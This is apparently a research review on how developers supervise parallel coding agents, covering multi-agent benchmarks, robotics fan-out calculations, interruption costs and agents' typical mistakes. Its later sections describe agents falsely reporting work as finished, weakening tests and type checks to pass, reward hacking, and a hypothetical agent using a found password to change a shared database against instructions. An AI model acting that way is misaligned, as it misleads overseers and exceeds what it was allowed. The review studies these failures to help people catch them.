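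Geng and Neubig also tested the engineers without worktrees, in one shared folder with only instructions to keep out of each other's way. They scored 56.1% on the libraries and 55.5% on the papers, and the papers score was lower than the single agent's. Adding engineers didn't always help, and eight did worse than four on the libraries. The manager's plan could matter more than the number of agents. In two runs on the same library, the pass rate was 34.3% when the manager assigned a file that many tests depended on and 8.7% when it never assigned that file.

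Li and colleagues studied subagents in commercial products by running 354 tasks in Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, once with subagents available and once without. The table shows the share of tasks solved at the two extremes, 100 bounded repairs to existing projects and 28 long tasks made up of dependent pieces of work.

| Product | Repairs: alone | Repairs: subagents | Long tasks: alone | Long tasks: subagents |
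|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 71.0% | 71.0% | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| Claude Code | 83.0% | 59.0% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| Kimi Code | 77.0% | 59.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

There were only 28 long tasks, so the gains amount to one task for Codex and four for Claude Code. The losses on repairs are larger. Across all the tasks, runs with subagents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens and took longer on average in all three products.

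The failures resemble those a developer has to plan for. Li and colleagues identified 804 coordination problems, a third of which involved shared files or other shared state. In one library, a subagent wrote a function that returned file permissions as a number, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". In another task, the main agent gave each of 20 subagents a job and waited for all of them to finish. It assumed they had two hours, but the whole task had a 40-minute limit. Time ran out before it could combine their work, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

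*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) studied building whole programs, where there should be plenty of work to divide. On 30 random tasks from each of two benchmarks, Codex's subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. A single agent given the same budget did as well as the subagents or better.

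Subagents helped more on hard tasks that involved rebuilding an existing program, but much of the gain came from extra checking. When told to examine the original program first, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent gained 6.7 of the 8.8 points that subagents had added. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which checked its work for longer before stopping, subagents added only 2.8 points. Dividing tasks may therefore become less necessary as models improve.

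Dividing the work also left gaps between the parts. When a team of agents rebuilt the interpreter for the Lua programming language, nine subagents each wrote a library, but no agent built a mechanism in the core program that two of the libraries needed. The missing mechanism accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that the single agent passed and the team failed.

Teams of agents may be more useful for investigation than for writing. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) found that teams beat single agents at three to seven times the cost. A lead agent that delegated only the planning, then wrote and checked the code itself, did as well as one that delegated every stage, at half the cost. The planning agents mostly investigated how an existing program behaved. But on tasks that came with a ready-made structure, delegating the writing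 helped most.

### What carries over to a developer

The findings about files probably also apply when a person assigns the tasks instead of a manager agent, since two agents working in one folder will overwrite each other's work either way. The findings about interfaces should apply too, because a person who forgets to specify the unit of money will get the same mismatch as a manager agent that forgets.

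The success rates apply less well to the billing project. In CooperBench, each agent saw only its own feature, whereas the developer in the billing project has written both specifications and can read both diffs. The other experiments mostly split one large job into parts, which adds the work of explaining the parts, waiting for them and joining them together. The type annotations and the endpoints were separate jobs from the start, so running them at the same time shouldn't multiply the computing needed, though it still takes the developer's attention. If agent B split its three small endpoints among subagents, however, it would be in the situation where Li and colleagues found no benefit or a loss.

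There is little direct evidence from studies with people. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers short coding tasks, with and without a tool that maps dependencies and schedules tasks that share a file to run one after another. With the tool, participants completed tickets at a 63% higher rate. But the tool also kept logs and displayed each agent's status, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better planning.

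## How many agents can one person supervise while doing other work?

A developer who is also writing difficult code can probably supervise one or two agents, and someone who does little else can manage about three. These are estimates based on a calculation from robotics, some small studies of developers, and older research on interruptions, because nobody seems to have measured the limit for people who are also writing code by hand.

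### The calculation for robots

In the early 2000s, robotics researchers wanted to know how many robots one person could operate. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work usefully without attention. Interaction time is how long a person spends on the robot each time it needs attention. A robot alternates between the two, so it takes up this share of the person's time:

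share = interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)

If one robot takes a quarter of the person's time, four robots take all of it. The largest number of robots that one person can keep working, called the fan-out, is therefore one divided by the share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) use an example to explain the "plus one" in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. If three interactions fit into one robot's neglect time, the person can deal with three other robots before the first one needs attention again. The person can therefore supervise four robots, but if a fifth were added, some robot would always be waiting.

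Crandall and colleagues call a team of different robots feasible if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to attend to the rest of the team. So a robot that needs attention every four minutes can't share an operator with one that takes ten minutes to sort out, even if the second robot rarely needs help.

### The same calculation for a developer

Suppose, for illustration, that agents A and B can each work for 20 minutes before they need the developer, and each then takes five minutes of the developer's time. The fan-out is 20 ÷ 5 + 1, or five agents. But five agents would fill the developer's entire 25-minute cycle, leaving no time to write the billing rules. Each agent takes 20% of the developer's time, so two agents take 40% and leave 15 minutes of each cycle for billing.

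This leaves out the time spent switching. Suppose the developer needs another three minutes each time to remember what the agent was doing and why, while the agent waits. The interaction now takes eight minutes and the cycle takes 28.

| Agents | Developer's time, no switching cost | Developer's time, 3 minutes per switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 57% |
| 3 | 60% | 86% |
| 4 | 80% | not possible |
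| 5 | 100% | not possible |

Supervision takes a slightly larger share of the developer's time if the three minutes are spent getting back into the billing rules after the agent has restarted. The agent's cycle is then still 25 minutes, of which the developer loses eight, so two agents take 64% of the developer's time. In practice, the developer probably loses time both when switching to the agent and when returning to the billing rules.

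The developer can reduce the share by having the agent run for longer or by shortening each interaction. Olsen and Goodrich warn that longer runs can increase it instead. They imagine a robot that works alone for a long time if its operator describes the world and the goal in formal logic. Writing the description would take so much effort that the robot would need more attention overall. Similarly, a developer who spends half an hour extending a specification to avoid two five-minute questions loses 20 minutes, unless the longer specification also prevents mistakes.

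### Why people fall short of the limit

In experiments that Olsen and Wood published in *Fan-out* (2004), eight people at a time raced to find targets in mazes, each with 18 simulated robots available. The simplest robots stopped at the first obstacle, while the most capable ones planned a path around nearby obstacles. In mazes with more obstacles, people kept an average of 1.5 simple robots or 5.1 planning robots active. In mazes with fewer obstacles, the averages were 1.8 and 9.1. The number a person can handle therefore depends heavily on how capable the robots are and how hard the task is, and any fixed number for coding agents will go out of date as the models improve.

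Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time in advance, by putting a robot in a random place and timing how long it made progress. These times were too long, because users often redirected the robot early when they saw a dead end ahead, or gave it short, easy goals because they didn't trust it with longer ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The two most common fan-out formulas gave estimates that were too high, and the actual fan-out fell further below the limit as the gap between the operator's estimate and the robot's ability grew. Similarly, a developer who checks on a coding agent every five minutes gains little from its ability to run for an hour.

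Some of that checking is reasonable. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end. Similarly, an agent that has copied the wrong pattern for the endpoints will produce code at a steady rate, and its tests may pass.

Agents also have to wait for the developer. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula:

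fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone waits when its operator is busy with another drone or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell simulated one person supervising four military drones. Counting the waits reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and the largest cause was operators failing to notice. The reduction was still 36% when the drones were highly automated and the operator stepped in only for exceptions. In the billing example, if the developer is absorbed in a difficult rule and each agent waits 15 minutes before the developer notices, the fan-out falls from five to two.

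Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four agents that each took 20% of the developer's time would keep the developer busy 80% of the time, even before any work on the billing code.

People with too many agents to supervise tend to neglect some of them. Crandall and colleagues measured neglect and interaction times with one group, used them to predict how well a person would manage three robots, and tested the predictions on 24 other people. The predictions were mostly close, but they underestimated performance in complicated mazes with robots that needed frequent instructions, because people stationed the robots in different areas and ignored any robot with no target nearby. The researchers had predicted that two robots would do as well as three in those cases. A developer with four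 open sessions may likewise be supervising only two of them.

Estimates for drones and missiles also vary widely. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reports estimates of five, eight and twelve vehicles per operator, but they can't be properly compared because the studies differed in how automated the vehicles were. People can also supervise more vehicles simply by thinking less about each one. In one experiment with combat drones, operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and hit more things that were not targets.

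### Where coding agents differ from robots

A drone that waits too long may miss its target or run into trouble, but a coding agent that has finished or asked a question can sit idle until the developer returns with little harm done. The developer can therefore ignore an agent for much longer than its neglect time. Fan-out is the number of agents that one person can keep busy, and a developer with billing rules to write has no particular reason to keep agents busy.

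But while agent B's finished branch sits unmerged, the developer may change the invoice record or merge agent A's types, and the endpoints will then need another round of work. The developer also forgets why the task was set up as it was. Waiting an hour probably doesn't matter, but waiting a week might.

The second difference is that most interactions with a robot are brief, whereas a coding task ends in a review that can take longer than the agent's run. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a person reading carefully gets through 20 to 40. Suppose an agent runs for 15 minutes and its diff takes 25 minutes to review. The fan-out is then 15 ÷ 25 + 1, or 1.6, so the developer can't keep even two such agents busy. A third would only lengthen the queue of unread diffs. If each task needs 30 minutes of the developer's attention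 for specification and review, the developer can finish at most two tasks an hour, however many agents are running.

Also, a robot searching a maze always has more of it to search, but when agent A finishes its annotations, somebody has to find another suitable task and write instructions for it. A project may not have many suitable tasks at any one time. Olsen and Wood saw something similar in their races, where the number of active robots fell as the targets ran out.

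Finally, Crandall and colleagues assume that the robots' jobs are independent. The developer's work and agent B's are not, because agent B's endpoints call a function that the developer is still writing. A decision about billing can therefore interrupt agent B's work, and a question from agent B can make the developer reconsider a decision about billing.

### The stages of supervision

The interaction time in the formula covers several kinds of work. The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervision of automated systems, such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots, into five stages. The supervisor plans what the system should do, teaches it by turning the plan into commands, monitors it as it runs, intervenes if something goes wrong, and learns from the result. An intervention may lead back to teaching, and learning leads back to planning.

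Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, examined how well these stages fit coding agents. They watched 19 experienced developers work for about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects, thinking aloud, and then asked them to draw their way of supervising as a diagram. From this they derived seven stages:

| Stage | What it means in the billing project |
|---|---|
| Plan | Write the specification for agent A |
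| Monitor | Watch its edits and test results as they appear |
| Wait | Leave it running and write billing rules |
| Review | Read the diff and run the checks |
| Teach | Tell it to replace the two annotations that accept any value |
| Manual fix | Correct a one-word mistake by hand |
| Update assets | Add "no annotations that accept any value" to the project's standing instructions |

With coding agents, a plan in ordinary language already serves as the command, so teaching happens mainly after a review finds a problem. Sheridan counted checking the finished work as part of monitoring, but the developers treated it as a separate stage. The developers also wrote down what they had learned in files for the agent to read next time, whereas Sheridan's supervisor only had to remember it.

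Waiting for one agent to finish gives a developer time to delegate to another. While waiting, some of the 19 developers planned a task for another agent, and others did unrelated work or watched YouTube. Several alternated between waiting and monitoring during the same run.

The stages also show why it is optimistic to assume a single five-minute interaction. Suppose agent A runs for 20 minutes before its question, 15 minutes after it, and 10 minutes to revise the annotations. The developer spends five minutes on the specification, one on the answer, eight on the first review, one on the comment and four on the second review. This fairly easy task therefore takes 19 minutes of attention and 45 minutes of running time, so the developer is occupied for about 30% of the 64 minutes. A task that needs three or four rounds of review, teaching and waiting will take much more attention.

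Park and colleagues then used the stages to analyse 102 Reddit discussions from May to August 2026. In a random sample of 30, they marked 1,114 relevant passages. Only 73 were about monitoring agents as they ran and 74 about waiting, compared with 366 about review, 230 about updating assets and 204 about planning. The counts reflect what people like to write about rather than how they spend their time, and Park and colleagues had picked the discussions with the most relevant passages.

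The people in these discussions described several ways to spend less time supervising. Some put more work into the plan, with explicit limits and a definition of "done", so they could leave the agent alone for longer. Some had other agents look for stuck sessions or review the code first. Others replaced repeated comments with a hook, a small program that runs automatically at a fixed point in the agent's work. One hook ran the most relevant test after every edit and immediately returned any failure to the agent. Some developers made small corrections themselves because typing the instruction would have taken longer.

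Park and colleagues didn't measure whether any of this saved time or improved the code. They also showed the 19 developers Sheridan's stages before asking them to draw the diagrams, which may have influenced what they drew.

### What happens with three sessions

The most detailed evidence on parallel sessions comes from the interviews and experiment by Long and colleagues. Of the 14 experienced users they interviewed, eight usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. Each person's maximum was between three and eight, except for one who had sent small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions.

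These people were not writing much code by hand. On average, they estimated that they did 45.3% of their coding with parallel sessions, 48.6% with a single session, and 6.1% without AI. They started a second or third session mainly to fill the time while the first one ran. One said that with five or six sessions, they were almost always answering questions or redirecting an agent. Three sessions is therefore typical for people whose main job at that moment is supervising, and it would be a mistake to plan on running that many while also doing a full day's work on billing rules.

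All 14 found it a burden to coordinate and monitor the sessions. One forgot what they had told the agent in the first window by the time they returned to it. Most kept every session visible on one or more screens, but still missed things when they looked away. They usually stepped in when an agent finished a task, asked for clarification, hit an error, or took unexpectedly long. Requests for clarification and errors were the most urgent of these events, and also the ones people missed most consistently. Many of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues had found that even a "finished" message can be misleading.

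Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, a planning and monitoring tool, to reduce this burden. It shows all the sessions on one dashboard, and when an agent has a question, its card turns yellow and blinks.

They tested ParallelPilot on 16 developers at their own company, nearly all of whom were fairly new to parallel sessions. Each developer worked on two small programs, one with ParallelPilot and one with only the ordinary GitHub Copilot tools. Half used ParallelPilot first. For each program, the developers had 20 minutes to complete six tickets, which are short descriptions of wanted changes. The last four rows of the table show average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

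| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Developers who completed all 6 | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking the agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
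| Success in redirecting an agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The developers divided their time about the same way with the tool as without it, a quarter on planning and three quarters on monitoring, so the 63% gain in speed evidently came from doing both faster. The difference might have been larger without an order effect, because six of the eight people who used the tool first said they applied what they had learned from it when they later worked without it.

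The gains in the last two rows were not statistically significant. The tool helped people see which agent needed their attention, but they didn't feel noticeably better at judging or correcting the agents' work. One of the two participants who did not prefer the tool worried about giving up control and said they ended up "not thinking as hard".

The experiment also left out the slowest part of the job, because nobody had to review code, manage pull requests or merge anything. The researchers compared recordings with the resulting code to confirm that each completed ticket matched a real change, but called this a lightweight check. If review took ten minutes a ticket, the extra 1.5 tickets would add 15 minutes of reading to a 20-minute exercise. The developers also had no other work to do while they supervised the agents. The result shows that a good display can help a person keep about one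 more agent running for 20 minutes, but not that someone writing billing rules could do the same all afternoon or that the extra code would be worth merging.

### The time it takes to get back to work

In the simplest version of the calculation, a developer supervising two agents has 60% of the day left for other work, but that time comes in pieces of perhaps seven or eight minutes. That may be enough to rename some variables. Working out what a customer owes after changing plans twice in one month is harder to fit in, because the developer has to keep several rules in mind at once and each interruption can mean starting again.

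Researchers studied how programmers resume interrupted work long before coding agents existed. *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (DeLine and Parnin, 2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes. *Resumption strategies for interrupted programming tasks* (Parnin and Rugaber, 2011) analysed recordings of programmers at work and found that they resumed programming within a minute of an interruption in only 10% of sessions. They started editing without first looking at other parts of the code in only 7%. An earlier version of the study reported a sample of 10,000 sessions by 85 programmers. Although the tools have changed greatly since then, developers probably still need to rebuild their picture of the problem after an interruption, at least for code they still write by hand.

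More recent figures are rougher. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from on-screen interruptions when fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes when doing architecture and security work. It also cites a study of 17 developers and 4,910 tasks, in which self-interruptions could be more disruptive than interruptions by other people. Checking an agent's progress out of curiosity is a self-interruption, and turning off notifications won't prevent it.

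These are second-hand figures from work without coding agents, so they may not apply exactly. But if they are roughly right, three minutes is too low an estimate of switching time for difficult work. Suppose the developer needs ten minutes to get back into the billing rules after each five-minute interaction. One agent then takes 15 minutes out of every 25, or 60% of the developer's time, and two agents would need more time than the developer has.

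The developer can avoid most of this lost time by letting the agents wait. If the developer deals with both agents once an hour, that takes ten minutes, and getting back into the billing rules takes another ten, leaving 40 uninterrupted minutes for billing. Each agent works for 20 minutes and is idle for most of the rest of the hour. That much idle time would be a poor use of robots, but it gives the developer far more time for billing than answering each agent immediately would.

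According to *Counting the Wait* (2026), which studied forced waits in computer tasks, interruptions at natural boundaries between tasks are reliably less disruptive than those in the middle of a task. *Souffleur* (2026), a paper about displays for voice assistants, summarises findings that people resume work faster if they get a warning and review their goal before the interruption. It also reports that people tend to finish interrupted work faster but with more stress and effort, so a developer who feels productive with four agents may also be under more strain.

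In the billing project, the developer should therefore finish the rule for upgrades, run its tests, write a note such as "next: downgrades on the last day of the month", and only then look at the agents. Half of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed kept similar notes for their agents' sessions, recording decisions and results in text files.

If a developer checks on agents once an hour and one stops to ask a question after two minutes, it will do nothing for nearly an hour. The developer can reduce that risk by answering the agent's questions before turning to other work.

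## What mistakes do agents make on bounded tasks?

The most troublesome mistakes on bounded tasks look like success. If an agent crashes or gives up, the developer loses some time but knows what happened. The mistakes in this table usually come with a confident summary and passing tests, and the developer might miss them for different reasons.

| Mistake | Why it escapes notice | Example from the billing project |
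|---|---|---|
| Unfinished work reported as finished | The developer relies on the agent's summary | An endpoint returns the same amount for every invoice |
| Plausible but wrong logic | The code runs, and no test covers the case that fails | Any customer can open any other customer's invoices |
| Changes outside the task | They take up a few lines in a long, mostly harmless diff | Agent A changes how a function counts seats |
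| Needless or duplicated code | It works | Agent B writes a second pagination function |
| Weakened checks | The check reports success | Agent A adds a comment that makes the type checker skip a line |
| Unauthorised actions | They leave no trace in the diff | Agent B creates a table in a shared database |

### What developers run into

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often saw over-engineered solutions, 41% often saw false claims of completion, and 39% often saw plausible but incorrect output. Over a longer period, 65% had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain. These figures are impressions, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. The researchers recruited people through social media and a paid survey panel, and discarded about two thirds of the 583 submissions as incomplete, rushed or otherwise suspect.

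Many survey respondents also found it demanding to supervise agents and look for these mistakes. Although 83% said agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents gave both answers. Respondents most often found it demanding to understand code they hadn't written, track changes across files and sessions, and deal with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete. People who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other tasks, as the developer does in the billing project, were also more likely to say that agents had made their work less satisfying.

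Developers probably undercount the mistakes that are hardest to see. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, many of them coding agents, and sorted the complaints into 23 kinds of failure. They then showed 73 experienced users short scenarios of these failures. The failures users rated most serious were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. While 13 of 17 people had received overconfident answers, only 5 of 17 had known an agent to bypass a security control, and 4 of 17 had seen one pass a check without achieving the check's purpose. The last two failures may be rare, or people may seldom catch them. Before seeing any scenarios, only about half of the 73 users could describe a specific failure.

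### Unfinished work reported as finished

The developer told agent B to use a fixed invoice total of $49 in the tests, because `calculate_invoice` wasn't ready. If agent B puts that amount in the endpoint for fetching an invoice, every customer gets a total of $49. Agent B might still report that all three endpoints are complete and every test passes. The tests do pass, so nobody notices the mistake until a customer on a different plan opens an invoice.

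The developer asked for a placeholder, but a placeholder shouldn't look like finished code. Raising an error that reads "billing not implemented" would make the unfinished part hard to overlook.

Mittal and colleagues found 6,623 failures in the Reddit posts, and in 10.3% of them the agent gave a false report of what it had done. One agent reported that 15 files were up to date, but the user later found that it had missed one and written a function that no other code called. In another 4.5% of the failures, the agent stopped before the task was complete.

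A pull request's description can be wrong in the same way. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) classified agents' pull requests whose descriptions did not match their code. In 45.4% of these, the description listed changes that the code didn't contain. In 22.0% it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was generic or unfinished. Descriptions of changes that hadn't been made were most common in work on tests and bug fixes. In refactoring, the description more often left something out, so that is the more likely problem with agent A's description. The percentages cover only mismatched pull requests, so they don't measure how often descriptions are wrong.

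### Plausible but wrong logic

Suppose agent B writes this code for fetching an invoice:

```python
def get_invoice(invoice_id, user):
    require_login(user)
    return find_invoice(invoice_id)
```

The function confirms that the user has logged in, finds the invoice and returns it, but never checks whether the invoice belongs to the user's account. A customer who changes the invoice number in the web address from 5012 to 5013 can therefore read somebody else's invoice.

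This fault is common and serious. OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks the main risks to web applications. According to *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026), broken access control has led that ranking since 2021, and missing or faulty checks on individual records lead OWASP's separate ranking for interfaces between programs. *ABSENTIA* (2026) describes an access-control flaw that, in November 2025, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers behind more than 10,000 submissions to ICLR, an AI conference.

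A missing ownership check is hard to see because every line in the function is correct. To notice it, a reader has to know who may see which invoice, and the function doesn't contain that information. *ABSENTIA* contrasts this with SQL injection, a fault that lets a user's text run as a database command. A scanner can trace that text from the request to the database. A missing ownership check leaves no such path to trace, and two established scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, found none of 30 known access-control faults.

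A check can also be present but wrong. It might check permission for a different object, rely on an account number supplied in the request, or let someone change a record when they only have permission to read it. *Suspected Until Inspected* also reports that coding agents struggle when the rules about permissions span several files. The rules are spread out this way in the billing project, where the login check, the account owners and the invoices are each in a separate file.

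The endpoints can also have less dramatic faults. The endpoint for creating an invoice might accept a negative amount, a description a million characters long, or a field that marks the invoice as already paid. Errors might also be inconsistent. A request for someone else's invoice might get "not found" from one endpoint and "forbidden" from another, which is easy to miss without comparing the two because each reply looks reasonable by itself.

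### How often generated back ends are insecure

In the BaxBench benchmark, a model writes a small server-side program for a web application from a formal description of its endpoints. The benchmark tests whether the program works, then runs attacks against it. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, ran 28 of these tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, in a single request without tools, and with Claude Code running Opus 4.7. Each model did the tasks once as written and once with a list of security requirements selected by Farinha's own tool. FastAPI and Flask are Python web frameworks.

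| Model and framework | Plain task: working | Plain task: working and secure | With requirements: working | With requirements: working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, FastAPI | 26 | 17 | 21 | 18 |
| Opus 4.7, FastAPI | 23 | 16 | 18 | 15 |
| Opus 4.7, Flask | 24 | 18 | 19 | 16 |

Between 25% and 35% of the working programs written from the plain task did not count as secure. This may slightly overstate the problem, because the security tests for two of the 28 tasks can never return "secure". The requirements cut the insecure share by about a third or more in every run, but fewer programs worked, so the number of programs that were both working and secure barely changed. Some programs failed because of the tests themselves. For instance, one rejected the test password `pass1` as too short, which is what a careful developer would want. Others really were broken, including one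 that rejected every valid expression. With 28 tasks and one attempt at each, the differences between columns could easily be chance.

None of the 28 programs that Opus 4.5 wrote from the plain task limited the length of input fields or how many requests or resources a user could consume. When the task included the requirements, 25 programs limited input length and 16 limited use. Farinha concludes that models can often write a protection but don't reliably guess that it is wanted. This is a good reason for agent B's specification to state who may read an invoice. Stricter code can also introduce faults. One program treated an unexpected field in a login request as a failed login, so it would have rejected a user with the right password and shown a misleading error.

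SusVibes is a harder benchmark because it uses large existing projects. To build it, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, collected 186 features that programmers had written with a security flaw and later repaired. They removed each feature, gave an agent a description that didn't mention the flaw, and ran hidden tests for function and security. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working solutions. Its code worked for 57.0% of the tasks but was also secure for only 11.8%.

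One of its solutions changed the password check in Django, another web framework. When an account had no usable password, the new code returned an answer immediately instead of taking the usual time. An attacker could measure the difference and work out which usernames existed. An ordinary test of the login page would pass because the answer was correct.

People had made a security mistake in each of these features, so the results don't show how often agents introduce flaws in everyday work. But they do raise doubt about how much instructions help. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent which type of flaw to avoid, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. Perhaps the name of a flaw is too general to help much. "Only an account's owner and our billing staff may read its invoices" gives agent B more specific guidance than "avoid broken access control".

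### Changes outside the task and code nobody needs

While annotating the customer module, agent A might find a function that counts suspended seats as active. This looks like a bug, so agent A changes it. The change is one line among 140 lines of annotations, which the developer skims because annotations are harmless. If the company does charge for suspended seats, the next invoice for every customer who has them will be too low.

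Of the failures that Mittal and colleagues counted in the Reddit posts, 13.0% were violations of explicit instructions, 11.5% were departures from an agreed plan, and 7.5% were work outside the task. A rule such as "edit no other file" therefore reduces the risk of unrequested work but doesn't eliminate it. The developer can easily check whether agent A followed that rule, because a diff lists the files it changes, but an unrequested change inside the permitted file takes more care to find.

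Needless code is harder to object to because it works. Agent B might write its own function for splitting the invoice list into pages, although the one in `subscriptions.py` would have worked. Months later, a developer who doesn't know there are two functions might fix a bug in only one of them, and customers would still see the bug on half of the company's pages. One Reddit user described reviewing a plan in which the agent proposed a new email service for a project that already had one. Correcting the plan at that point takes one sentence, while removing the duplicate after other code depends on it may take an afternoon.

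### Weakened checks in agent-written types

Agent A has to keep working until the type checker reports no errors. It can clear the errors by describing the code's types correctly, but there are quicker ways.

| What agent A writes | Effect on the type checker | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `seats: Any` | Accepts every value | A caller can pass a customer's name as the number of seats |
| `cast(int, seats)` | Treats the value as a whole number | The value does not change, so the text "12" is still text |
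| `# type: ignore` | Reports no type errors on that line | A later, unrelated mistake on the same line also goes unreported |
| `seats: Union[int, str, float, None]` | Accepts nearly every call | The function receives no value at all and fails |
| `if plan is None: return 0` | Finds no missing plan to complain about | A customer whose plan is missing pays nothing |

The last row is the most dangerous for a billing system because it changes what the program does. Before agent A's edit, looking up the price of a missing plan stopped the program with an error that somebody would investigate. Now the function returns zero, and the program continues and sends an invoice for that amount. The developer asked for annotations that don't change behaviour, but the type checker can't detect that this line does.

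*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 agent pull requests with 269 human ones, all of which changed types in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type annotations. Agents added the `any` type an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 times for people. They also more often used casts and a marker that makes the type checker treat a value as never null. Their pull requests contained between 5.5 and 6.7 different advanced type features on average, compared with 2.7 in the human ones, so some of the added complexity may have been unnecessary.

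These are averages per pull request, so larger changes would raise the agents' counts, and the agents may have had different tasks. The agents also differed from one another; GitHub Copilot, for example, removed more uses of `any` than it added.

Lee and colleagues report that maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of the human ones, and suggest that type problems may be slipping through. But maintainers rejected 42.6% of the agents' requests and only 2.6% of the human ones, so most of the human requests apparently had no decision yet. Among requests with a decision, maintainers accepted about 52% of those from agents and 91% of those from people. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that maintainers prefer the agents' types.

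Suppressing a type error is sometimes the right choice. In *AgenticTyper*, Pohle (2026) used ten parallel agents to add types to two old JavaScript projects totalling 81,000 lines. The agents cleared all 633 type errors in 20 minutes for about $25, whereas an experienced developer had needed a full working day. An automatic comparison after each edit confirmed that the programs still behaved the same. To clear all the errors, though, the agents inserted 409 comments that suppress them. Pohle judged 383 necessary, either because the code was valid but no annotation could describe it or because the error was a real bug that a person should examine. The other 26 were avoidable, for example where an agent had suppressed the same problem in several places instead of fixing its source.

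Pohle's agents labelled the bugs they found with comments, so a developer could search for them and work through them. Without the labels, the type checker would still have reported no errors, and a developer relying on that result might have assumed the bugs weren't there.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means meeting the measure of success without doing the intended task. AI companies train coding models partly by rewarding output that passes tests, which can also reward tricks that get past the tests. The same problem can arise within a single task if the specification defines agent B's work as finished when all the tests pass, because the agent can change a test to make it pass.

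Suppose the test for an unauthorised request fails because agent B's endpoint returns the invoice. Agent B could add the ownership check, or it could change the test's expected reply from "not found" to "success". Either change makes the suite pass, and editing the test breaks no rule because the developer allowed agent B to write that file. Mittal and colleagues found a simpler version, in which a user asked an agent to make failing tests pass and the agent marked them to be skipped. Cases of this general kind made up only 1.9% of the failures in the Reddit posts, but they are among the hardest for a user to notice.

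Benchmarks have the same problem. Compagna (2026), writing for the software-security company Endor Labs, reports on the company's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Composer 2.5 on SusVibes. The first scores were strong, especially for Opus 4.8, but some were too high, partly because agents had found answers left in their working folders or had reproduced the projects' published repairs from memory. After the company corrected the scores, the agents still scored far lower on security than on function. Agent B can't recall a published repair for the billing project, because there isn't one, but it can always read the results that the tests in its folder expect and write code that returns exactly those.

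A shortcut can also affect later work. If the developer merges a dozen unexplained `# type: ignore` comments from one agent, a later agent will find them in the main version of the code, where they look like accepted practice. Rejecting the comments before merging is safer.

### Actions nobody authorised

Suppose Agent B's tests fail because the test database has no table for invoices. The agent's specification forbids database changes and tells it to stop and ask if something is missing. Instead, it finds a password in an old configuration file, connects to the database the whole company uses for testing, and creates the table there. The tests now pass. The diff contains only the three endpoints and their tests, all of them fine, so the developer doesn't learn about the table until a colleague asks where it came from.

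Reviewing the diff more carefully would not have helped, and developers who review code carefully don't necessarily check an agent's actions as carefully. Wu and colleagues asked how often people approved agent actions without looking closely. They covered seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files containing passwords. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action this way, compared with 67% of the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only 20% of all respondents kept a log of what their agents did.

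Of the developers who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it does not seem to be only because heavier users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

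In 4.2% of the failures in the Reddit posts, the agent took a consequential action without permission, and in 1.3% it bypassed or disabled a security control. Those shares are small, but one such action can do much more damage than an unnecessary function.

### What newer models have improved

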